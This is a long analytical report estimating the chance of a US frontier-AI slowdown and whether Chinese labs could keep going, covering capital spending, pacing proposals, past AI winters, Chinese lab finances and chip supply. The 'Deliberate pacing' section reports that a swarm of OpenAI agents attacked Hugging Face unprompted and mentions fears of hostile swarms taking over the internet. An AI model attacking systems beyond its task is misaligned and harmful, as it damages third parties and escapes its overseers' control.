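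Over the next few years, spending limits are more likely to cause a slowdown than a sudden scientific barrier is. Capital spending by the four big companies has almost tripled in two years, and another tripling would take it to about $2.2 trillion in 2028. Bank of America forecasts up to $1.16 trillion of capital spending by the big cloud companies in 2027, with $163 billion more going out than coming in. Spending growth has to slow at some point, and compute growth will then slow too unless chips improve fast enough to compensate. The main uncertainty about this kind of slowdown is whether better methods would make up the difference, which is more likely if AI keeps speeding up the research.

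Chinese labs would probably hit a true plateau too. If the limit is money, American labs reach it first because they have the largest budgets.

### Deliberate pacing

US labs began to hold themselves back in the summer of 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked to. Siegler writes that in August OpenAI said it was pausing development of its most advanced models while it worked on possible misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend), and that Anthropic had also held models back. The labs had no formal agreement. Siegler also mentions less noble explanations, including a shortage of compute and a wish to control costs before going public. Despite the pause, OpenAI had GPT-6.2 on sale by the end of November.

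*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) turned these separate decisions into a programme. Amodei argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development, and because a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, outside evaluators would work inside the labs with nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The first is the only step a company can take alone, and Anthropic committed to it at once. The second needs government help because some kinds of coordination between competitors raise legal problems.

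Pacing in this sense means slowing development rather than halting it. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. A delay that long could pass the test, which requires a year of lost progress. But he also believes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, and he says that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. If he is right, pacing without China would usually delay progress by less than a year. A longer delay would first require an agreement with China or a wider US lead.

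On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Six weeks is less than an eighth of the required year. If METR is right that the company now advances twice as fast as it did a year ago, it could lose six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 21 months at the old pace. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors do not seem to have considered the delay a serious commercial loss.

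His proposals for legislation go further. They include safety tests that would let the government block a model and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If a new generation takes six months and the longest wait adds three more, the pace would fall by a third, which is still less than a half. The effect would be smaller in practice because other work could continue during the wait. The power to block models could slow labs much more if officials used it often.

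Critics of the plan think it is too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain a company determined to evade them, and says that labs have not kept their promise to give evaluators full access. thezvi also believes that the US lead over China leaves more room to slow down than Amodei suggests. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

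The AI Futures Project proposes the most ambitious timetable. According to Axios' *First look*, its plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. That would easily pass the test. But the plan depends on a verified slowdown by both the United States and China, and a treaty that also held back Chinese labs would prevent the scenario. The scenario would be possible only if China did not join the slowdown or broke the agreement.

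Washington is a large obstacle to all of these plans. Axios describes a gridlocked Congress and a Trump administration that has only just accepted the idea of AI safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, concedes that his audience probably won't listen. The White House planned during the summer to vet frontier models before their general release, but vetting delays release, not training, and labs could keep using the models internally. Most technology leaders want more freedom, and even Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

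Two things could change the politics of a slowdown. Data centres became a major issue in the midterm campaign, and the Democrats' victory in November makes limits on building them more likely. Such limits would slow the growth of compute even if nobody intended them to slow AI. A serious accident would probably have a larger effect. Amodei feared in September that within six to 12 months a hostile swarm might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. After something like that, a government that now rejects a slowdown might order one within weeks, with no time to negotiate with China first.

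### What past AI winters suggest

AI has had two generally recognised winters. The first lasted from about 1974 to 1980. Researchers had promised machines that could translate, understand speech and reason, and the results disappointed the governments that paid for the work. In Britain, a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 led the government to end support for AI research at all but a few universities. In the United States, Congress had told the military to fund only research with a direct military use, and the defence research agency DARPA cut its open-ended AI grants.

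Funding returned in the 1980s as companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. They often also bought expensive computers built to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. The programs were costly to maintain and failed on unfamiliar cases. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines collapsed because ordinary computers could do the same work for less, and DARPA cut its AI spending again soon after. This winter lasted until about 1993, though some historians extend it by several years.

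AI had two winters in the 70 years from the field's founding in 1956 to 2026. Excluding the 12 years of winter, when a new one could not begin, that is two in 58 years, or about 3.4% a year. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two cases: if winters begin at random at a constant rate, the 95% interval for the yearly chance runs from about 0.4% to 12%. The estimate also depends on the starting year, since there has been no winter in the 14 years since 2012, when neural networks began their present rise.

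It is also unclear whether either winter would have passed the test. Funding and confidence fell, but researchers kept working, and some of the methods behind today's neural networks matured in the late 1980s. A few officials could end the first boom because they controlled most of its funding, whereas today's labs have many investors and hundreds of millions of users. But continued progress now requires raising hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which it did not in 1974. Neither winter was deliberate, so the past gives no base rate for pacing.

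### The yearly chance

The estimates below are judgements and don't come from any of the sources. Each slowdown counts once, under whatever started it, because a plateau could easily set off a bust.

A reasonable range for the chance that a financial bust halves the pace of frontier AI progress for two years is 1% to 3% a year. A severe bust is much more likely, perhaps 20% a year given the state of the debt markets in late 2026. But if only one in ten severe busts slowed progress that much, the yearly chance would be 2%. The proportion is this low mainly because the largest companies have the cash to keep funding frontier training. Someone who expects them to abandon it in a recession would use a higher proportion.

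A technical plateau also gets 1% to 3%. The acceleration in 2026 makes one unlikely in the next year or so, but limits on spending make one more likely towards the end of the decade. Deliberate pacing by the US without China gets 1% to 3% as well. Nothing labs have done voluntarily has come close to meeting the test, so almost all of that probability comes from a possible government order, most likely after an accident.

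Together, these give a yearly chance of 3% to 9% that a qualifying slowdown begins, with about 5% as a middle value. The historical rate of 3.4% is near the bottom of this range, which seems right because the industry depends on borrowed money and some of its leaders want to slow down. If the yearly chance stayed the same, the probability of at least one such slowdown beginning within five years would be between 14% and 38%.

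## Whether Chinese labs would keep going through a US slowdown

The scenario requires at least one Chinese lab with enough money and ambition to work towards TAI while American labs slow down. People who find this likely usually assume that Chinese AI is insulated from American investors. The events of 2026 support only part of that assumption, because Chinese AI shares crashed while American companies were still increasing their spending.

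### The case for insulation

Chatham House expects China's mix of state and private money, and its cheap, practical products, to soften a bust. DeepSeek drew on both kinds of money in one of the largest Chinese fundraisings ever. It first sought 50 billion yuan and raised about 100 billion, or $15 billion, according to *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The battery maker CATL and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, were among the biggest investors. Company records also list two state-owned phone operators, China Mobile and China Telecom, as investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. These investors earn most of their money from batteries, phone contracts and games, so they could still afford to back a lab after a fall in American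 AI shares.

China's large technology companies also have profitable older businesses. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The Financial Times reported at the end of that year that ByteDance planned capital spending of about 160 billion yuan for 2026. Together these plans come to around $43 billion a year, roughly 6% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026.

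Direct state funding is smaller than its reputation suggests. In March 2025 China's planning agency announced a national venture fund that is expected to raise about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for AI, quantum technology and other fields. That is about $7.5 billion a year across all these fields, half of what DeepSeek raised in a single round. Cities add subsidies, such as vouchers for computing time. The state could spend much more, but a weak economy limits how much. *AI is not enough to arrest China's decline*, an opinion column in The Business Times, cites independent estimates that put China's real growth closer to zero than to the official target of 4.5% to 5%.

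A small lab can also survive on a rich owner's money, as DeepSeek did when it began inside Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. Liang still owns 67.4% of the company and is worth $55 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). But nearly all of that fortune is his stake in DeepSeek, which investors value at $86 billion. He would lose much of it in a crash, just when the lab needed the money.

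### The stock fall of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the STAR50, an index of AI and chip companies listed in mainland China, had fallen 40% in less than four months. The fall erased about $480 billion of market value, according to *In China, the AI bubble has already burst*, a Reuters report published in The Indian Express. The Nasdaq, the American index with the most technology shares, was then only 6% below its record.

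Reuters found no single trigger for the crash. Traders blamed high prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres. The STAR50 traded at nearly 250 times its companies' yearly earnings at its peak and still traded at about 100 times after the crash, against 30 for the Nasdaq 100. Shares in Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, which make optical parts for data centres, fell around 60% as Washington moved towards a ban. Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis quoted in The Week's *Why China’s AI bubble is bursting*, also pointed to weak demand in China and the lack of government stimulus.

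State-backed investors sold shares during the rally to restrain it, so Beijing was not trying to keep prices as high as possible. This counts against the idea that the state will always support AI companies when markets fall, although letting share prices drop is different from letting a leading lab go bankrupt.

The crash mostly hurt companies that make chips and equipment. Labs raise much of their money privately, and DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target while shares were falling. Moonshot had raised $3.5 billion in July, against a goal of $1 billion to $2 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). It then planned one more private round and a Hong Kong listing as soon as the end of the year. Hong Hao, a fund manager interviewed by Reuters, expects the crash to stop many companies from listing. Early investors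 need a listing to get their money out, and without one they will be slower to fund the next round. The effect on the labs may therefore appear in 2027.

Shares in the labs themselves have also fallen because of competition. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) was at times worth as much as the carmaker BYD, although it had earned only $106 million in the previous year. Fortune (2026) reported that Z.ai lost 40% of its value in two days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. A fall like this weakens one lab because investors think another has become stronger, so it is weak evidence about whether China as a whole would keep going.

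The best-placed Chinese lab can raise a great deal of money even during a Chinese crash, and the scenario needs only one lab to continue. The stronger claim that Chinese AI finance is stable is hard to defend after 2026.

### What a US bust would add

Capital controls would give China some protection. CNN, quoted in The Week, judged that strict limits on foreign investment in Chinese markets made the Chinese crash unlikely to spread abroad, and the same limits should slow a panic spreading into China. But the start-ups that most need new investors are choosing Hong Kong, the most exposed market, where foreigners can buy and sell freely. Z.ai and MiniMax are listed there, and Moonshot wants to be.

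A US bust would also reduce some Chinese companies' sales. Innolight and Eoptolink supply American data centres. MiniMax earned 73% of its revenue outside China in the first nine months of 2025, and its top markets there were the United States and Singapore, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). But American customers who had to save money might switch to Chinese models, which Graylin says in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cost about a tenth as much as American ones.

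Mass layoffs at US labs might also make it easier for Chinese labs to hire, since a low salary in Beijing or Hangzhou would become more attractive. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what US labs do. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

The largest effect would probably be on what Chinese investors believe. DeepSeek is worth about 86 times its annualised revenue because investors expect better models to earn far more than present ones. If OpenAI failed despite annual revenue of $50 billion, they would have good reason to doubt that. How much they doubted it would depend on why OpenAI failed. A crisis that started with debts on American data centres would be little evidence against the technology, while a plateau in AI progress would discredit the whole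 case for investing in both countries. If the US government ordered a slowdown for safety reasons, Chinese investors might even become keener, since the technology would still be improving and the Chinese labs' strongest competitors would have slowed down.

### What Chinese labs earn and spend

Of the four best-known start-ups, only MiniMax and Z.ai publish accounts. Their figures below come from MiniMax (2026) and The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). DeepSeek's revenue comes from The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*, which relied on unnamed sources. Moonshot's revenue and Z.ai's share sale come from Exame's *Na guerra da IA chinesa, Z.AI paga o preço da corrida* (2026).

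| Lab | Revenue | Net loss, first half of 2026 | Money recently raised or held |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $1 billion a year, annualised, autumn 2026 | Not published | $15 billion raised in autumn |
| Z.ai | About $140 million in the first half of 2026 | About $300 million | $4 billion share sale in July |
| MiniMax | $117 million in the first half of 2026 | About $360 million | $1.3 billion in cash at the end of June |
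| Moonshot | $200 million a year, annualised, mid-2026 | Not published | $3.5 billion raised in July |

Z.ai's revenue rose fivefold in a year. According to Caijing's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026), MiniMax's annualised revenue passed $800 million in August, more than three times its average rate in the first half. Both companies' losses have shrunk relative to revenue. China Innovation Watch calculated in January that each was losing over $10 for every dollar it earned. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai lost about $2 per dollar earned and MiniMax about $3.

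MiniMax and Z.ai could survive a two-year US slowdown at their present rate of spending. MiniMax's cash would last a little over two years if it kept losing money at its first-half rate (excluding items such as changes in the value of its shares). Z.ai's share sale alone would cover more than six years of losses.

However, staying in business costs much less than building TAI. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and found that the cost of training a frontier model was growing 2.4-fold a year. If that spending grew at the same rate, a similar programme would cost about $29 billion in 2026 before salaries, though this is a rough extrapolation. The last column of the table adds up to about $24 billion, so the four start-ups together could pay for roughly ten months of such a programme.

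Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier on far smaller budgets than American labs. Z.ai, for example, spent about $310 million on research and development in the first half of 2026. But Chinese labs had American models to learn from, and without them they would need to pay for many more failed experiments.

Sales cannot yet fill the gap. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together have about 10% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's revenue is $50 billion a year and Anthropic's is above $65 billion, so the six would have about $11 billion. Other available figures are roughly consistent with this. The four start-ups' combined revenue is about $3 billion, if Z.ai meets J.P. Morgan's forecast of 5 billion yuan for 2026. China AI Map (2026), an anonymous tracker and therefore weak evidence, puts Alibaba's AI revenue at $4.9 billion.

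Most of this money pays for the chips and electricity used to answer customers' requests. MiniMax kept 17.9% of its revenue after these costs in the first half. If the six companies kept the same share of $11 billion, they would have about $2 billion a year for research, staff and everything else, or a fifteenth of the estimated frontier budget. Revenue would have to grow about fifteenfold at that margin to cover the budget. Two or three years of growth like 2026's would be enough, but a US frontier programme would probably cost more by then, unless the slowdown held its cost down.

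Chinese labs also earn much of their income abroad, whereas in the scenario it comes from China. If MiniMax still earned 73% of its revenue abroad in 2026, its Chinese customers paid it only about $31 million in six months.

#### Price competition and open weights

According to China Innovation Watch, DeepSeek's low prices set off a 92% drop in what Chinese companies charged for access to their models in 2024. In September 2026 another cheap DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, pushed down the share prices of MiniMax and Z.ai. Bloomberg describes a "DeepSeek death zone" in which a competitor can hardly survive unless its models are better or cheaper.

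Yet prices have also gone up. Exame reports that Z.ai raised its prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026 and that use of its platform still grew by 400%. DeepSeek's revenue passed $1 billion partly because it charged more. Customers will evidently pay for models that can do useful work, at least while few companies offer them.

Fast growth in cloud sales creates another problem, because a lab that is short of chips has to choose between serving customers, who pay now, and training its next model. Every answer uses chips and electricity, so each new customer costs about as much to serve as the first. Z.ai used to sell models that customers ran on their own machines, but its cloud service grew from 15% of revenue in early 2025 to 87% a year later. Li Di, an AI entrepreneur, told Beijing Business Today, in an article that Caijing republished, that this is a return to charging for computing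 resources, as cloud companies do.

Publishing a model's weights makes the model harder to charge for, since any cloud company can run it and keep the revenue. Chinese labs publish weights anyway for commercial reasons. According to Graylin, Alibaba wanted to bring customers to its cloud business, DeepSeek to attract researchers, and MiniMax to build a following among developers. According to Tech Policy Press, a lab with few chips would struggle to serve all its users itself, so it gives up less by letting other companies serve them.

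The labs could become less open if money became tight. MiniMax has already changed its licence so that companies must pay for commercial use, according to OraCore's *China’s Open-Source AI Play Is Pressuring U.S. Labs*, and Graylin says that Alibaba is debating whether to protect its revenue instead of giving models away. Politics may also make the labs less open. In July Xi Jinping called for more open source, but in the same speech he warned about how AI was advancing, and The Wire China (2026) suggests that limits on open-weight models may now be necessary. Closed models would probably earn more at home, but the labs would lose some of the worldwide attention that helped them find investors.

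Competition has already reduced the number of contenders. Caixin Global (2025) reported that several of the start-ups once known as China's "AI Tigers" had stopped building their own large models because of the cost. DIGITIMES's *New Chinese AI service startup analysis* forecast a severe shake-out in 2026. Consolidation may make the scenario more likely, because a few survivors with more money and chips each would have a better chance of reaching TAI than a dozen labs that undercut one another.

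### Whether China leads in putting AI to use

Many people believe that China is ahead of the United States in using AI, though not in inventing it. If they were right, Chinese labs could expect a large and growing income at home even after an American bust. The Chinese government wants AI to be widely used. Its "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and directs ministries and local governments to promote AI in industry, science and public services.

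There is evidence that China leads in adopting AI. Graylin notes that more than 100 million people use ByteDance's chatbot every day and that China installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots. *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in The Freedom Frequency, argues that China coordinates the spread of AI through its economy better than America does. It also cites a Stanford survey in which 84% of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and China specialist, said in October that China was many steps ahead in applying AI.

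A *Foreign Affairs* article of November 2026, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval summarizes in detail in Russian, argues that the United States is well ahead. American companies are more than twice as likely as Chinese ones to use cloud computing, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. This matters because most companies get AI through software they already use. When small Chinese hospitals tried to adopt DeepSeek in 2025, many had no system that could collect the data it needed, and some rural ones still kept records on paper. Many institutions bought all-in-one machines with DeepSeek installed and never connected them to their other software.

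The article also gives reasons to doubt that central planning helps. For example, AI+ lists "global cooperation" among its priorities, and local officials who follow the plan closely might fund that instead of health care, where AI already works. State-owned companies and officially favoured suppliers can also keep poor products on the market when customers would otherwise abandon them.

Some of this evidence is old. The 76-country comparison of cloud services that placed China in the bottom half dates from 2022, and Z.ai's cloud revenue has grown nearly thirtyfold in the year since the first half of 2025. Surveys of AI use are not decisive either. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a McKinsey survey from March 2025 in which 56% of respondents in Greater China and 57% in North America used AI. In November 2025, Microsoft put the figures at 15.4% of working-age people in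 China and 26.3% in the United States. Even on Microsoft's figures, China has 2.6 times as many users as the United States because its population is so much larger.

What users pay matters more to the scenario than how many there are, and the *Foreign Affairs* argument is stronger on this point. Chinese companies have never spent much on software, which helps explain why China's roughly 150 million working-age AI users generate only a tenth of the revenue of two American labs. Robots and factory systems may well make Chinese industry more productive without giving the labs much money for research.

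### Whether Beijing and the labs aim at TAI

A well-funded lab may still have no interest in building TAI. In its 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, China promises to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, and that was a safe reading of it in government documents from 2017. Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that this reading no longer works, because the plan mentions general-purpose large models separately.

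She describes the leadership as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and doesn't conclude that Beijing has joined a race. AGI is missing from the plan's executive summary, and "explore" is a mild word in a document full of targets. But the idea of AGI is reaching top leaders. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi.

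Founders of Chinese labs speak about AGI more openly. DeepSeek's Liang has described three routes to AGI that the lab is betting on, and the heads of Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba have explained how they expect to get there. Several of them think AGI will need experience of the physical world. Some of this is advertising. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, for example, gave his account shortly before the company went public. Liang's statements carry more weight because he controls his company and could keep paying for research that earns nothing for years.

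Other prominent people in China reject the goal. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says that China concentrates on practical problems while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions. *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026) cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who told the New York Times that China is running "a different kind of race", to spread AI widely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and warns that American attempts to win could provoke it into doing so. If that is right, a US slowdown would make a Chinese race less likely. But *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’ China cannot afford* (Zhou, 2026) reports a Chinese academic's warning that losing would weaken China's power and could even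 affect its position over Taiwan.

Beijing's actions may be better evidence than anyone's statements. In January 2026 Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but according to 80,000 Hours, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect China's chip industry. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would probably have let them buy the chips. The decision makes more sense if Beijing cares about self-sufficiency and believes it has time.

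Labs may not need to aim at AGI to make progress towards TAI. Other Chinese companies regard MiniMax as purely commercial, yet in February 2026 it claimed that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Having AI write code is a step towards AI that improves itself, and MiniMax took that step because programming tools sell well. Qian therefore advises against judging Chinese ambitions by how often people use the word AGI.

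Commercial motives would be less likely to keep Chinese labs going without a leader to follow. While American labs keep advancing, a Chinese company can copy a method that it knows will work and charge less for the result. After a US slowdown, it would have to risk billions on unproven ideas. DeepSeek might do so because of its founder's interests, and a technology giant might if it expected to dominate the market. A company in a price war would be more likely to make its existing models cheaper.

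### Two precedents for state money in a bust

Solar power is the most encouraging precedent for China. American venture capitalists put over $25 billion into clean technology between 2006 and 2011 and lost more than half of it, as Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan calculated in 2016. The best-known failure was Solyndra, a solar panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a $535 million federal loan guarantee. Meanwhile, the state-owned China Development Bank offered Chinese solar companies credit lines worth tens of billions of dollars. The companies built far more factories than the market needed, and prices collapsed. By 2022 China had over 80% of world capacity at every stage of making solar panels, according to the International Energy Agency.

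State credit did not protect individual solar companies. Suntech, once the world's largest solar panel maker, defaulted on its bonds in 2013, and its main Chinese subsidiary went bankrupt. A new owner took over its factories, and the industry continued. Similarly, China could still reach transformative AI first if Moonshot or MiniMax failed, as long as somebody took over their researchers and chips.

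But solar panels were a mature product. Chinese companies already knew how to make them and could buy complete production lines from Germany, Switzerland and the United States. They won by making a known design more cheaply, and buyers in Europe, and later in China, kept ordering panels throughout with the help of subsidies. Chinese output also helped cause the American bust, so China was not just filling a gap left by others. Nobody yet knows how to build TAI, so there is no design to make more cheaply, and export controls block the most important equipment. The solar precedent fits cheap AI models for everyday use much better than it fits TAI.

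Japan's Fifth Generation project was closer to a search for something new. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year programme to build computers that would reason with logic and large stores of knowledge. It hoped Japan would lead American computer makers instead of following them. The ministry spent roughly $400 million and kept funding the project after the second AI winter began.

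The engineers built working machines with hundreds of processors running in parallel, but few companies wanted them. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the special hardware lost its advantage, and the later breakthroughs in AI came from neural networks, which the project had not relied on. The project's funding outlasted the AI winter, but the project still failed to take the lead in AI because its planners had committed to the wrong method a decade in advance.

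China today is less likely to make that mistake, since several labs compete and pursue different methods. The risk would increase if Beijing responded to a US slowdown by merging the labs into one national project, which would solve some of their money and chip problems but reduce the variety of methods being tried. The Japanese project also alarmed the Americans. DARPA started a computing programme in 1983, partly in response, and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. A visible Chinese push for TAI might likewise persuade Washington to end a slowdown early.

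### The chance that Chinese labs keep going

The following estimates are judgements, like those for the US slowdown. Each is the chance that at least one strong Chinese lab stays funded and keeps trying to build models more capable than anyone has built.

- If the cause is a US financial bust, the chance is about 65%. DeepSeek and the technology giants would probably have the money, but they might prefer to spend it on cheaper products.
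- If it is a technical plateau, the chance is about 30%, since Chinese investors would have the same reasons as American ones to give up.
- If the United States slows down deliberately and China doesn't, it is about 85%. Most of the remaining risk is that Chinese companies are content to sell what they have.

The three causes had the same range of 1% to 3% a year, and weighting them equally gives an average of 60%. A reader who takes the Five-Year Plan as a serious commitment to AGI could raise all three figures, while one who thinks Chinese labs keep going only because they have an American leader to chase should lower them a good deal, especially the figure for deliberate pacing.

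## Whether China could get enough chips

A Chinese lab that stayed funded through a US slowdown would still need chips, and it could not buy enough in China today. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. In the autumn of 2026, the US government began closing the main route by which Chinese labs get access to American chips.

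### Where Chinese compute comes from

Chips differ in computing power, so analysts measure a country's compute by the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 8.8 million for 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. The total includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

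Other counts are lower. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 1.8 and 4.8 million. China's own count is 1,882 exaflops, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). If that count measures the 16-bit calculations common in AI, it equals about 1.9 million H100s, presumably excluding chips rented abroad.

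Chinese companies rent about 1 million of the 4.6 million chips in IFP's estimate. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives a similar number, 1.2 million. It estimates that rented chips provide a fifth of all Chinese compute, but a third of the compute that can train the most advanced models, because they are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. Most of the rented chips are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. The labs could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

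Smuggled chips, the hardest share to measure, make up about another fifth, according to IFP figures in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, it estimated 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The monitoring group C4ADS traced chips through Chinese universities, middlemen in Southeast Asia and shell companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Enforcement has an effect. After Malaysia began requiring export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

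China could legally import many more chips, but Beijing still blocks most of Nvidia's H200s, with exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Chinese companies have instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026. Most of these are a product for gamers and designers that falls just under the export limits. Many H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them in if the shortage got worse.

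The rest comes from Chinese chipmakers, especially Huawei. IFP expects US-designed chips to provide about 65% of China's compute in 2027, leaving roughly 3.1 million H100-equivalents to come from other suppliers, presumably nearly all Chinese.

### What the sixteenfold ratio counts

The most quoted comparison, from IFP, is that the United States has 16 times as much compute as China. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, describes this as a ratio of training compute, which excludes the chips used to answer customers' requests. ChinaTalk applies the same figure to the top labs in each country.

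The ratio is smaller, about seven to one, when all AI chips are counted. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips. Chips are counted by location, so one that a Beijing lab rents in Johor counts for neither country. Part of the difference between seven and 16 probably comes from chips that are unsuitable for frontier training. By ChinaTalk's shares, only about 60% of Chinese compute is suitable.

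The gap in annual production is much wider. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. That figure must include chips that factories in Taiwan make for American designers. If China could not import chips or rent computing power, it would fall further behind each year as long as American companies kept buying chips.

How each country divides its chips matters as much as how many it has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. China as a whole now has more than that by IFP's count, but it spreads them across many companies and uses.

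### The rental crackdown

The US rule of November 2026 requires a licence for any overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a small cluster of roughly 760 H100s. It also requires licences for advanced chips shipped to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. As written, it does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese firm could still rent chips in Virginia until officials change the rule.

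Companies reacted quickly. Oracle had already cancelled a lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials raised concerns. Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and has been looking for capacity in Europe. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company's shortage could worsen over the next two years.

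The clearest case of a delay is Z.ai's overdue GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as its predecessors. An unnamed source in the Reuters report in The Business Times said that Z.ai had hoped to finish it by the end of the year and that the computing restrictions could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Obstacles to distillation had already contributed to the delay, and any further delay from the restrictions is still a forecast. Meanwhile, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which reuses an older base of 750 billion parameters. The company claims that a new design lets this model match others three to four times as large.

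In ChinaTalk's model, China's frontier compute falls a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028 for every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops. Stopping roughly half of the rented compute would produce the six months in the article's title.

It is doubtful that the rule will stop that much. It exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems. The owner of the two largest Johor sites earns 69% of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, and ByteDance's main product is a recommendation system. Middlemen have also evaded earlier rules. One middleman, Megaspeed, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and is now under criminal investigation in the United States. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule at all.

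Chip shortages affect some Chinese AI companies more than others. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips and have priority access to the best Chinese ones, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai have neither advantage. A long shortage would probably leave the first three as the main Chinese contenders.

### The domestic supply chain

Making an AI chip requires a design, a factory to make the processor, a supply of very fast memory, and manufacturing equipment for the factory. China has all of these in some form but is behind in each.

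#### Chip design

Huawei's strongest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which started shipping in 2022, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware rates one version above the H100. Such ratings depend on the number format, because the Huawei chip supports very low-precision arithmetic that the H100 does not. The Ascend is clearly behind Nvidia's latest chip, Rubin. In that low-precision arithmetic, the Ascend 950DT performs 2 petaflops and Rubin performs 35, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Rubin also has twice the memory and moves data in and out of it about five times as fast.

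Huawei says its next training chip, the 960DT, will be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. This is probably the chip that the Institute for Progress expected to match Nvidia's H200 no earlier than late 2027. Even so, Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

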